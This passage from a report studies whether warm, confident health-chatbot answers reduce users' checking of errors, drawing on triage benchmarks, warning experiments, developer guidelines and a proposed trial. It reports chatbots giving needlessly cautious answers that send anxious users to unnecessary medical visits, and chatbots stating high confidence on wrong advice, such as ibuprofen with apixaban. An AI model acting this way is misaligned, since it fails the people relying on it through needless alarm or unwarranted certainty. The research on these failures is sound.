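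The model's stated confidence doesn't help users pick out the mistaken answers. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 answers that under-triaged an emergency. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23, but they also did so in 95.6% of all answers with a confidence rating.

### Harmful advice and missing advice

An answer can be dangerous because of what it recommends or what it leaves out. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), since updated with 2026 models, measures both. It uses 100 cases based on questions that family doctors and other generalists sent to specialists, with ten variations of each. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for how appropriate they were and how much harm taking or omitting them could cause. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated the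 action agreed.

The worst AI system gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions rather than harmful recommendations. Doing nothing had more potential for harm than following the advice of any of the language models.

Under this scheme, recommending ibuprofen to someone on apixaban is harmful advice, which is less common than omission. An omission would be an answer about her knee that recommended nothing wrong but didn't tell her when a painful leg needs urgent attention. Omissions were the hardest errors to notice in Park and colleagues' experiment, and missing medical advice is probably at least as hard for a layperson to spot.

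The reported share of omissions may be too high, however, because the automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may reasonably leave to the doctor who asked. The questions also came from doctors with puzzling cases, so the 24.6% figure does not estimate how often a chatbot endangers a patient who asks about an everyday complaint such as a sore knee.

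None of these triage and safety tests varied the warmth of the answers. They show that current systems sometimes give false reassurance, but not whether warmer answers do so more often.

### An illustrative calculation

If warmth makes errors more frequent and also makes users more likely to accept them, the two effects multiply. The following figures illustrate this and are not estimates for any real chatbot.

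Suppose 10% of a neutral chatbot's answers contain an error and users accept half of those errors. Accepted errors then make up 5% of all answers. Now suppose that warmth adds 7.4 points to the error rate, the average in Ibrahim's study, and doubles the odds of accepting a wrong answer, roughly as in the trivia experiment. The error rate becomes 17.4% and acceptance becomes 67%:

0.174 × 0.67 = 0.117, or about 11.7% of all answers

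| Assumption | Answers with an error | Errors accepted | Accepted errors as a share of all answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral chatbot | 10% | 50% | 5.0% |
| Warmth only increases acceptance | 10% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Warmth only increases errors | 17.4% | 50% | 8.7% |
| Warmth increases both | 17.4% | 67% | 11.7% |

The rise in errors contributes more than the rise in acceptance, and it is also more disputed. If Shi's group is right that warmth itself adds few errors, the answer is closer to 6.7% than to 11.7%. The effect on acceptance is also uncertain. The trivia experiment's 95% interval for acceptance runs from 52% to 80%, which would put the last figure in the table between 9% and 14%.

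The starting error rate matters even more. Adding 7.4 points assumes that warmth raises the error rate by the same amount in good and poor models. If warmth instead multiplies the odds of an error, the coefficient in Ibrahim and colleagues' statistical model implies a factor of about 1.53. An error rate of 10% then rises to 14.5%, and accepted errors reach 9.7%. For a model that starts at 2%, the error rate rises only to 3%. Accepted errors still double, from 1% to 2% of answers, but that is an increase of one answer in a hundred instead of nearly seven.

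The calculation also assumes that users accept the extra errors as readily as the old ones. They might accept them more readily, because some of the extra errors agree with what users already believe, so they have little reason to question them. But users might easily reject an absurd error, however kindly the chatbot put it. Nobody has measured both effects in the same experiment, and the two studies behind the figures made the chatbot warmer in different ways, one by training the model and the other by rewriting its answers.

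## How answers can reassure without discouraging checks

Developers can limit the harm from wrong answers by making them rarer or by helping users catch the ones that remain. They can help users catch errors without keeping them frightened. The woman with the sore knee could stop worrying about a clot and still ring a pharmacist about the tablets, if something in the answer prompts her to check them.

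### Warnings that AI makes mistakes

Popular chatbots usually display a line such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, then ran an experiment to test whether fuller warnings have more effect. Of 500 US adults, 116 saw only the usual line, below a simulated chatbot conversation. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing one risk with an example of a health conversation going wrong. In one example, somebody asks how to prepare for starting a family with a partner, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband.

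Some people got cards about the risks of AI in general, and others about its risks in health. Some people in each group also read about the features of language models that cause these risks, such as the difficulty of tracing a statement to its source. Everyone then read the same five conversations, with answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Average trust in chatbots for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the usual line and 2.73 with the cards. People's confidence in deciding when to rely on a chatbot did not improve (3.97 with the line and 3.85 with the cards). The table gives the effects in standard deviations, including those on how much people preferred a chatbot to a web search for each kind of help.

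| Outcome | Effect of the cards | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in chatbots for health information | −0.45 | < .001 |
| Confidence in deciding when to rely on them | −0.14 | .227 |
| Preference for a chatbot: medical questions | −0.29 | .006 |
| Preference for a chatbot: living with a condition or impairment | −0.30 | .008 |
| Preference for a chatbot: therapeutic support | −0.25 | .055 |
| Preference for a chatbot: healthy living | −0.11 | .441 |
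| Preference for a chatbot: companionship | −0.07 | .596 |

Cards about health lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than general cards did. Explaining why the risks arise made no clear difference.

The experiment did not measure whether participants caught errors or checked answers, so it can't show whether the cards made them more vigilant or just more distrustful of everything. Participants also gave their ratings in the same session they read the cards, and the effect may fade over time. Every group saw the usual line or the cards, so the results don't show whether the usual line has any effect.

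The written comments may explain why confidence didn't improve. Many people concluded that they should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. One participant had thought some of the example answers were fine until they read about the problem on the card. This suggests that the cards can help people notice the errors they describe, but no set of cards could cover every drug interaction.

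People who knew least about language models trusted them most, and the cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed people. Only the better-informed became more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, and people who don't enjoy analytical thinking became less confident. These comparisons were exploratory, and the knowledge score came from just two quiz questions.

The companionship result is relevant to the woman because she wants information and comfort in the same conversation. A warning might make her trust the information less without making the comfort less appealing.

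The main weakness of a standing warning is that it appears with right and wrong answers alike, so, like fluent writing, it doesn't help the reader tell them apart. Zhou and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers, in which frightening messages worked better when they came with information about how to respond. "Ask a pharmacist before you take this with apixaban" includes such information, which "AI can make mistakes" lacks.

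### What the answer itself can include

A chatbot could give an explanation before offering comfort. If it tells the woman "It is probably the joint, because the pain eases with rest", she has a reason that she can compare with her own knee, whereas "Don't worry" contains nothing she can check. Research on consultations also favours explanations, which seem to relieve worry for longer. It gives less support for putting the explanation first, since there is little evidence that kind words stop patients from listening.

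However, an explanation alone does not protect users from errors. Zhou and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that AI explanations have tended to make people rely on the systems more without helping them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. A clear account of how ibuprofen reduces inflammation would make the bad advice more convincing.

An answer can state the condition its reassurance depends on. For example, it could recommend ibuprofen and add "this holds if you take no blood thinners". The woman doesn't know enough to judge whether ibuprofen is safe, but she knows what medicines she takes, so she can check the condition herself.

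An answer can state the conditions under which it holds and still reassure. Petrie and colleagues' trial of explaining a normal test result in advance suggests that a statement can calm people who understand its limits, though the trial didn't directly test stating conditions.

A chatbot can only state conditions it has information about. If it has no record of ibuprofen's interaction with blood thinners, it won't mention them. If it has that record and the woman has already mentioned apixaban, it should not suggest ibuprofen. Conditions therefore help most when the user has left out a relevant fact or the chatbot has overlooked one.

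Conditions also make an answer longer, and an answer with ten of them could go unread, as medicine leaflets often do. It makes sense to keep those that are common and would reverse the advice, and to name the drugs, because some people on apixaban may not know that it is a blood thinner. Each condition should be in the same sentence as the advice it limits, or people who stop reading early will miss it.

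If the answer names in advance the signs that should change the plan, the woman is less likely to apply today's reassurance to a new symptom.

Warnings about symptoms can make anxious readers more worried. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that chatbots are too cautious about health. They give the example of someone afraid of catching a brain-eating amoeba in the shower. Google's Gemini called the risk "extremely low" but still suggested watching for symptoms and seeking immediate care if any appeared. Guo and colleagues think this could easily set off a round of symptom checking. They are probably right about some readers. Pan's fear of his sedative, for example, began with a similar list.

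Wording can reduce this drawback. "See a doctor today if your leg swells" is more useful to the woman than "monitor your leg for swelling", which doesn't say what to do about swelling or when she can stop checking. The answer could leave out the signs of a risk as remote as the amoeba.

Few people will check every line of an answer, so the chatbot could point out the claim most worth checking. It should choose the claim where a mistake would do the most harm rather than the one it is least sure of, because chatbots tend to report high confidence whether they are right or wrong. An obvious candidate is a suggestion that someone already taking one medicine start another.

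Pointing to one line may make the others look safe. When Villavicencio and colleagues shaded only the uncertain words in an answer, people agreed with the AI more overall. A chatbot could also point to the wrong line. If it told the woman to double-check the exercises, she would use up her effort on something harmless.

### The answer about the knee, rewritten

A constructed version of the answer with all four features might read:

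> It makes sense to ask about this. Pain on the stairs that eases with rest usually comes from wear in the knee joint. A clot more often causes swelling and pain in the calf or the whole leg, and apixaban makes clots less likely. So if your leg isn't swollen and you haven't missed any doses, this is unlikely to be a clot. You should see a doctor today if the leg swells or turns hot or red, or if you have fallen on the knee. You need an ambulance if you have chest pain or trouble breathing. You shouldn't take ibuprofen, naproxen or aspirin for the pain, because they can cause serious bleeding with apixaban. Paracetamol is usually safer. The most important check is to ask a pharmacist whether a painkiller, including paracetamol, is safe with apixaban before you take it.

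This answer still reassures her, and it includes the reasons for the reassurance and the conditions under which it holds. But its biggest improvement is the corrected advice about ibuprofen, which has nothing to do with the layout. To test the layout more fairly, suppose the last paragraph still made the mistake of recommending ibuprofen with food, but ended the same way. She would still see the instruction to ask a pharmacist about taking it with apixaban, and the pharmacist would very likely stop her from taking it.

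That instruction works even if the chatbot has no information about the interaction, because it depends only on her taking apixaban and being about to take something new. It might still fail in practice, because the pharmacy may be closed at eleven at night and her knee hurts now.

There is also a good argument for moving the painkiller paragraph from the end to the top. It is the only part that could prevent an injury that night, and it currently follows the sentence that lets her relax. But she asked about a clot, and might skim anything that came before the answer to her question.

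### Asking for missing context first

Someone without medical training often doesn't know which facts matter, so a chatbot that asks questions first may avoid some errors. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which language models did well at identifying conditions when researchers gave them medical scenarios directly. Success fell by more than half when laypeople acted out the same scenarios with the same models.

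Sayres and colleagues, who work at Google, ran four studies with people who had health questions of their own. In the first, ten people tried a chatbot that answered immediately and one that asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight preferred the chatbot that asked questions first. One participant said the questions made it feel more like talking to a doctor.

The next study, with 11 people, used a chatbot that gave long answers with questions at various points in them. Only one of ten participants answered any of these questions directly. Some had not noticed them, and one took them for rhetorical questions to think about. Others had skimmed the text for the parts that seemed relevant. Users could easily miss a condition or a warning in the middle of a long answer in the same way.

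After a third study, which tested different layouts, the researchers put the questions in one column and the current best answer in another. In the final study, 130 people used both this version and an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. They preferred the new version for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, its fit with their situation and its understanding of their goals. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which they would choose next time. Conversations about the cause of a symptom averaged 5.0 turns with the new version and 3.3 with the ordinary one.

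All of these outcomes are users' opinions. Nobody assessed whether the answers were more accurate, and Sayres and colleagues cite work in which simply instructing models to ask clarifying questions made their performance worse. The new version also had a different layout from the ordinary one, which may explain some of the results.

A chatbot's questions could also make users less vigilant. The participant who thought of a doctor added that he felt "a little more confident" because the chatbot asked for more information before answering. That confidence is reasonable if the chatbot uses his answers. If it doesn't, the questions are just another authority cue, and a persuasive one because people associate them with careful doctors.

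The woman had already mentioned apixaban when the chatbot recommended ibuprofen, so asking which medicines she takes would have added no new information. The question might still have prompted the chatbot to use what she had said, and it would have given her a hint that medicines matter here. Some users, such as someone with crushing chest pain, need to read "call an ambulance" before they answer any questions.

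### Prompts to think before accepting

Designers can also slow users down with *cognitive forcing functions*, features that interrupt quick acceptance, for example by asking people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. According to the review by Zhou and colleagues, such features can reduce overreliance, even among people who don't enjoy analytical thinking, but the effects vary across tasks and users.

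The knee example suggests one reason for the variation. If the chatbot had asked the woman which painkiller she would choose, she might well have said ibuprofen, and the answer would then have confirmed her idea. Making people think helps when they know something relevant that they wouldn't otherwise use, such as a half-remembered warning in a leaflet. When they know nothing relevant, it is more useful to prompt them to ask somebody else.

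Prompts also take users' time and try their patience even when the answer is correct, and people learn to click through them. It would be sensible to show them only for advice that someone could act on within minutes and might regret following, such as starting or stopping a medicine.

### The case against caution

Most of these ideas add something to an answer, such as a condition, a list of signs or a referral. Guo and colleagues argue that caution of this kind has victims too. Their paper draws partly on the experience of two of its own authors, who have or have had OCD. The argument goes roughly as follows:

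1. Developers train chatbots to err on the side of safety.
2. For people with OCD or health anxiety, a cautious answer to a remote fear confirms that the fear deserved attention.
3. The resulting anxiety is harmful in itself and can lead to physical harm, for example through excessive washing, needless tests, restricted diets or avoiding clinics for fear of contamination.
4. Caution also protects companies from liability, so the most anxious users suffer partly for the developer's benefit.

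To illustrate this, they asked the public versions of three chatbots 21 questions in August 2025. One author, who had helped write the questions, labelled the answers without seeing which chatbot wrote each one.

| The answer | Gemini 2.5 Flash | ChatGPT-5 | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suggested an unnecessary medical visit | 11 of 21 | 4 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Acknowledged that the risk was low | 13 of 21 | 20 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
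| Emphasised worst cases | 4 of 21 | 3 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Reassured the user directly | 5 of 21 | 11 of 21 | 12 of 21 |

One question came from someone with chest pain that doctors had assessed more than 20 times and found harmless. The doctors had advised the person not to seek more reassurance. Gemini replied that it was not a medical professional and that the person should see one if worried. ChatGPT called the risk low and advised against going to the emergency department. It also suggested ways to manage the anxiety, recommended seeing a therapist and a cardiologist, and said what to do if new or severe symptoms appeared.

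ChatGPT's answer is plainly better, and it includes a warning, so an answer can be both cautious and sensible. But the study is a weak test of chatbots in general, as Guo and colleagues largely accept. A second rater labelled ten of the answers and agreed only moderately with the first. Their agreement on whether an answer encouraged symptom checking was barely better than chance.

The choice of questions is a bigger limitation. They were meant to expose excessive caution, and Guo and colleagues did not test for too little caution, so a chatbot that told everybody not to worry would have done very well. Qwen's results are therefore no evidence that it would recognise a real emergency.

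One objection is that people with OCD shouldn't use chatbots for reassurance. Guo and colleagues agree, but point out that many people don't know they have OCD. Diagnosis came about 5 years after the first symptoms in one study and nearly 13 in another. Another objection is that too much caution does less damage across a population than too little. Guo and colleagues reply that anxious people are not rare among those who look up symptoms, and estimate that 30% to 50% of them have health anxiety.

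Their best reply is that a chatbot can reduce both kinds of harm if it gets better at telling dangerous symptoms from harmless ones. A system that can barely tell them apart has to raise many false alarms to avoid missing anything. They want chatbots to improve this judgement without lowering standards.

In the meantime, developers have to balance needless alarm against missed cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 people asking about symptoms, the more accurate model would alarm 266 people needlessly and miss one serious case. Most of the 266 would have a bad evening and perhaps a wasted appointment, but someone with severe health anxiety could spend weeks checking. The one missed case could be fatal. Reasonable people could disagree about whether 266 needless alarms are too many, but it would clearly be wrong to ignore them.

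### When withholding comfort does harm

When the facts justify comfort and more worry would not help people do anything useful, a chatbot harms them by withholding it. This applies to the person with the chest pain, because more than 20 assessments are strong evidence and another vague referral would send them back to a doctor who has already asked them to stop.

The woman with the sore knee is less certain to be safe, but a refusal would serve her badly as well. If the chatbot had said only that it couldn't diagnose her and she should see a doctor, she might have lain awake or spent the night in an emergency department. That answer wouldn't have recommended the wrong tablet, but without a warning about ibuprofen, she might have taken some from her own cupboard.

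A chatbot should not reassure a user when it lacks the facts to support doing so. If the woman had mentioned a swollen calf, for example, the chatbot should have told her to seek medical care that night, though it could still have done so warmly.

### Limits on repeated reassurance

Even justified reassurance can become harmful for people who repeatedly ask for it, feel relieved and then ask again. Guo and colleagues therefore treat direct reassurance as neither good nor bad, since it may bring relief now but slow their recovery later.

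When a question contains nothing new, a chatbot could limit repetition by saying that the earlier answer still applies, gently mentioning that asking again tends to bring only brief relief, and suggesting something else to do. ChatGPT set Pan a limit on checking his blood pressure, but undid it by offering new criteria as soon as he asked again.

Setting such a limit by counting questions would be dangerous. A person may not mention that her leg is swollen until her eleventh question about it. The chatbot should look for new facts each time and respond to them in full, however often she has asked before. Otherwise, a chatbot that labels users as anxious could dismiss a real illness.

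A chatbot that refers back to an earlier answer also assumes that the answer was right. If the woman asked a second time whether she could take ibuprofen, "as I said, it's fine with food" would reinforce the mistake. Chatbots should treat repeated questions about an instruction differently from repeated questions about a fear, because asking about an instruction again may be the only sign that the user has started to doubt the advice.

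To recognise repetition across days, a chatbot needs a record of earlier conversations, which raises privacy concerns. Guo and colleagues strongly oppose giving AI companies details of people's mental health. They would rather have chatbots infer anxiety from how a question is phrased, for example when someone asks about rabies because they aren't sure whether a passing dog touched them. This protects privacy better, but a single question is weak evidence of a disorder.

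### What developers' guidelines ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents about how they want their models to behave. Anthropic released a new version of *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*). OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The OpenAI column below follows the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

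| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health answers | Respect professional norms and consider foreseeable harm | Speak frankly, like a friend with a doctor's knowledge, without needless caveats |
| Empathy | Attend to people's circumstances and do work they can rely on | Care about long-term wellbeing, but tell no white lies to make people feel good |
| Uncertainty | Be truthful about what the model knows and is unsure of | Sincerely assert only what Claude believes to be true, even when it is unwelcome |
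| Dependence | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves | Don't encourage reliance that the person wouldn't endorse on reflection |

Anthropic's document is more openly critical of caution in health answers. Askell and Carlsmith fault failing to answer medical questions well "out of excessive caution" and adding warnings that aren't necessary or useful. They also worry that a rule such as always recommending professional help could teach Claude to care more about protecting itself than about the person. Guo and colleagues make a similar complaint about liability. Elsewhere, Anthropic says Claude is not a substitute for professional advice or medical care.

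OpenAI has historically been stricter. An earlier version of its Model Spec included a rule to provide information "without giving regulated advice", according to a list in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Under that approach, according to an online summary by phosseini, a chatbot should tell a dizzy user about common causes such as dehydration and suggest seeing a professional, but not attempt a diagnosis. Mowshowitz compares the new Spec with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and considers them similar in practice, so the approach to health may not have changed much.

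The earlier OpenAI approach would probably give the woman a list of possible causes and less comfort. Anthropic's would give her an opinion about her own knee, which would be more useful if correct, but an error would carry more authority. A line telling her to ask a pharmacist about apixaban would fit both approaches, because it is specific and she can act on it.

Both companies reject comfort that depends on saying something false. OpenAI has retired most of its detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz regrets that this removed language about kindness and loving humanity, which he doesn't consider matters of style. OpenAI now uses "care" to mean reliable work at least as much as a gentle tone, and the research on warmth gives some reason to prefer that emphasis.

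The documents' most useful guidance on repeated reassurance is about dependence. Askell and Carlsmith want people to return to Claude because it does them good and not because they feel a compulsion. The posters in the OCD forum who wanted to stop asking would presumably not, on reflection, endorse a twentieth reassurance. OpenAI likewise wants its models to consider what a user might think after reflection, but Mowshowitz quotes a passage against treating that prediction "as a decision the user has already made". On that view, a chatbot should point out the pattern and leave the choice to the user, though someone with a compulsion may find that choice very hard to make.

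These documents describe how the models are meant to behave. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully meet the new Spec, according to a Reuters story relayed in 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). Askell and Carlsmith give a similar warning about Claude.

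## How to test for lowered vigilance

To find out whether readers have become less vigilant, researchers have to study the readers themselves, because scoring the answers isn't enough. Suppose two chatbots give the woman with the sore knee the same wrong advice about ibuprofen, one kindly and one coolly. Both answers would get the same score for accuracy, but she might ring a pharmacist after the cool one and go straight to bed after the kind one.

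### What benchmarks score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases marked in a fixed way. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is one of the best known in health. In each of its 5,000 cases, a model writes the next reply in a conversation, and a second model marks it against criteria that physicians wrote. In *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?*, Mirhosseini and Sefidgar (2026) reviewed eight benchmarks, including HealthBench, and found that the developers of only two had consulted end users directly.

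*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tests longer conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. GPT-4o plays the patient in 200 cases, and a separate GPT-4o judge marks the chatbot on seven dimensions, such as clinical judgement, exploring risk and supportive conversation. The judge matched the clinicians' agreed marks 94.2% of the time, while pairs of clinicians agreed with each other 89.4% of the time. The 125 model versions tested averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement but only 79.9 for exploring risk. These results are useful for assessing chatbots, but they can't show whether an answer lowers a user's anxiety, because the patient is a program.

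*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer to studying users. The researchers copied simulated conversations and changed only how the teenager responded. When the teenager pushed back against a chatbot's limits on diagnosis, medication or substance misuse, failures rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, unless the chatbot had special instructions about teenagers. This doesn't test for lowered vigilance, which would be a change in the user caused by the chatbot.

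*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark most relevant to reassurance. One of its scales, *advice restraint*, runs from 1 to 10 and measures whether a chatbot holds back advice when someone wants to be heard. In one case, a simulated teacher has found a lump near her collarbone and has a doctor's appointment in five days. She says facts are making her fear worse and asks the chatbot to keep her company and tell her that most such stories end well. A model instructed to be purely factual answered with lists of causes and research findings, and scored 1.

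That seems fair as a score for emotional support, because she had asked it to stop. But the score depends only on the transcript, so a kind reply could score highly whether the teacher kept her appointment or felt so much better that she cancelled it. Language models also did the scoring, and on a set of real support conversations, their scores correlated only moderately (about 0.40) with ratings by people who had taken part.

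Huang and colleagues also found that GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower on this scale than GPT-4.1, and that an instruction to listen instead of advising raised its score by 3.46 points. This suggests that in an experiment on warmth, telling a chatbot to be warm may change what it says as well as its tone, for example by making it less inclined to advise.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* that better benchmarks would not solve the basic problem. They distinguish two kinds of assumption behind a benchmark. *Task assumptions* are about the conversation, for example that patients describe their symptoms as fully as the test does, and researchers can check them by collecting real conversations. *Outcome assumptions* are about what people do with the answer, for example that they follow it, and checking them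 requires observing what people do.

### Trials with real people

Bean and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known trial of this kind. They gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and to choose the right level of care. Some people, chosen at random, had help from a language model, and the others used whatever sources they liked. Raman and colleagues summarise the results:

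| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models alone | 95% | 56% |
| People using the models | 34% | 44% |

The people with a language model did no better than those without one. A developer who saw only the table's first row would have expected them to do far better, at least at naming conditions.

Raman and colleagues tried to explain the 61-point gap between 95% and 34%. Accuracy fell to 83% when the models received descriptions written by users instead of doctors, then to 64% when the conversation ran over several turns. They attribute the remaining 30 points to what people did with the answers. The sizes of the first two drops depend on the order of the steps, and the last is the remainder after subtracting them.

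If the breakdown is roughly right, many participants could have got a correct answer from the conversation and didn't use it. That failure is almost the opposite of overreliance. The trial is strong evidence that researchers need to study people and models together. But it can't show whether comfort lowers vigilance, because the participants were acting out somebody else's illness and the researchers did not vary the tone or plant errors.

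The gap also appears outside medicine. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) turned 396 ordinary test questions into conversations between people and chatbots. They found that a model's accuracy alone did not predict how accurate people were when they used it.

Other trials have recruited as many people as a study of vigilance would need. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom checker and evaluated its diagnoses. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) invited 5,960 adults to join a study of chatbots that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Participants who used the specially designed versions were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians also rated the conversations, but a participant's extra confidence could reflect better preparation,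 less caution or both.

A trial of vigilance has to record what people do, because favourable opinions can be a poor guide to performance. Raman and colleagues describe a trial by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers preferred notes written with a language model's help but became no better at deciding which patients to test.

### A design for the whole chain

No published study has tested all four links together. The following design would come close. It has three factors with two levels each, which makes eight groups:

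- warm or neutral tone
- confident or hedged wording
- correct content or content with a planted error

Participants would be adults with a health worry of their own, because people asked to imagine an illness would have little to be relieved about. The study should recruit them through an app or from the general public, not from a clinic's waiting room. A clinician would speak to each participant first and send anyone with an urgent symptom for care. The study could cover three or four common complaints, such as knee pain or a mild headache, to keep the material manageable.

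For each complaint, clinicians would write one correct answer containing, say, ten factual statements. Editors would rewrite it in each of the four combinations of tone and wording. Other clinicians, who did not know the study's purpose, would check that all four versions made the same medical claims, apart from how certain they sounded. A separate group of readers would confirm that the warm versions seemed warmer but not more confident.

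The study would then run as follows:

1. At sign-up, several days ahead, participants read a short leaflet about common remedies. It contains the facts that the planted errors will contradict, so anyone who misses an error has at least had a chance to know better.
2. On the day, before an answer can affect any of these, they report their trust in chatbots, their general health anxiety and their state anxiety.
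3. They describe their symptom and read the answer, laid out as an ordinary chatbot reply. Format matters a great deal. Fraile Navarro and colleagues report that the required output format alone could move a model between 0% and 100% on a single triage case, and readers may be sensitive to presentation too.
4. They report their state anxiety again.
5. For ten minutes they can do as they like: reopen the leaflet, search the web, message a pharmacist or ask the chatbot more questions. The software logs all of it, and nobody mentions errors.
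6. They write down what they plan to do about the symptom.
7. Only then do the researchers ask them to mark any statements they think are wrong.
8. Some days later, and again after two weeks, the researchers find out whether they asked about the symptom again and whether they sought care.

The free period comes first because asking people directly about errors, as Park and colleagues did, prompts them to look for some. That period shows whether people check unprompted, and the marking task then shows what they can find when asked.

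| Link in the chain | Measure | Evidence against the link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The answer lowers anxiety | State anxiety before and after reading | Anxiety falls no further with warm or confident wording |
| Calm or an authoritative tone reduces scrutiny | Logged checking in the free period | People check equally often in every group |
| The reader misses the error | Statements marked as wrong | People find as many errors, with no more false alarms |
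| The reader acts on the error | Written plan | Plans leave out the wrong advice even when nobody marked it |

If 30% of people check a neutral answer and 20% check a warm one, such a study would need about 590 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need roughly four times as many to detect a ten-percentage-point difference in warmth's effect between confident and hedged answers. The trivia experiment on warmth had 199 participants.

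Some participants stop replying during follow-up. Cao and colleagues recruited 42 patients for their four-week diary study, and seven withdrew or lost contact. Those who felt reassured and stopped thinking about their knee may be the least likely to reply. With participants' consent, researchers could use health records to see who sought care, including among those who stopped replying. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) linked clinical records to the use of a chatbot that a hospital in Sichuan offered to randomly chosen patients when they booked appointments.

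Researchers would also have to sort repeat questions by content, to separate reassurance seeking from new symptoms and from doubts about the advice.

### Harmless errors and debriefing

The planted errors must be harmless, because no ethics committee should allow researchers to tell people on apixaban to take ibuprofen. Suitable errors include "paracetamol only works after a meal" and "an ice pack has to be in the freezer for a full day before you use it". During the screening call, the clinician would exclude anyone whom even these errors could harm.

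Readers may not bother to question a harmless error, such as a false claim about ice packs, so testing with harmless errors may make them look more careless than they would be about a dangerous drug. Errors in practical instructions are a reasonable compromise, because a reader might act on the instructions that evening. The researchers should also pilot the errors and keep those that about half of readers notice, since an error that everybody or nobody catches can't show whether tone makes a difference.

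A participant who asks the chatbot or the pharmacist about the false statement should get the correct answer at once, and the researchers would count the question as a sign of vigilance. Before leaving, everyone else who saw an error would get a written correction, an explanation of why the error was there, and a chance to withdraw their data.

Debriefing interferes with the follow-up, because someone who has just learned that the chatbot was set up to mislead her may trust it less for weeks, whatever its tone was. The people who saw only correct answers have nothing false to correct. With the committee's approval, the researchers could therefore delay their full explanation to this half of the sample for two weeks and use it to study repeat questions and care. The study would not show what people do over several days after accepting a wrong answer, so the researchers would have to rely on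 those people's written plans instead.

Telling participants on the consent form that some answers contain deliberate mistakes would put them all on guard. The researchers could instead say that they will explain some details of the study only at the end, and show every group the usual warning that AI can make mistakes.

### Separating reluctance from poor judgement

If readers of warm answers mark fewer errors, they may have become worse at telling correct statements from errors, or less willing to mark anything as wrong. *Signal detection theory*, which researchers use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two explanations. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses it to model how well job candidates check an AI's work.

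The method needs two percentages. The *hit rate* (H) is the share of wrong statements that readers mark as wrong. The *false-alarm rate* (F) is the share of correct statements that they also mark as wrong. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.253 and 20% becomes −0.842. d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures how well readers tell right statements from wrong ones, and is zero for someone who marks statements at random. The criterion is higher when readers need more evidence before they object to a statement.

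Suppose readers of neutral answers mark 60% of errors and 20% of correct statements. Then d′ is 0.253 + 0.842, or about 1.10, and the criterion is (0.842 − 0.253) / 2, or about 0.29. The table compares these values with two invented results for warm answers.

| | Errors marked | Correct statements marked | d′ | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral answers | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
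| Warm answers, readers more reluctant | 45% | 10% | 1.16 | 0.70 |
| Warm answers, readers discriminate worse | 45% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.48 |

Readers miss 55% of errors in both of the last two rows, so counting only missed errors would not distinguish them. The reluctant readers discriminate as well as readers of neutral answers do, but object less to everything. In the last row, readers raise as many false alarms as readers of neutral answers but catch fewer errors, so their objections are less informative. Their criterion also rises a little, which shows that poorer discrimination and greater reluctance to object can occur together.

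If ten of 100 statements are wrong, readers of neutral answers catch six errors and object to 18 correct statements. The reluctant readers catch 4.5 errors on average and object to nine correct statements. They miss 1.5 more errors and make nine fewer needless objections, so they are worse off only if a missed error does more than six times as much harm as a needless objection. With ibuprofen and apixaban it does, because a needless objection leads only to a phone call. With advice about ice packs, the reluctant readers may be better off.

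The remedies also differ. If warmth makes readers reluctant to object, a prompt to speak up could be enough. If a line such as "ask a pharmacist before you take anything new" brought their hit rate back to 60%, their false-alarm rate at a d′ of 1.16 would be about 18%, slightly better than with neutral answers. If warmth instead makes readers worse at telling errors from correct information, readers suspicious enough to catch 60% of errors would also object to about 32% of correct statements, perhaps including the list of danger signs. These readers need help judging the content, such as a condition they can check against their own medicines, or an answer without whatever in the warm wording distracted them.

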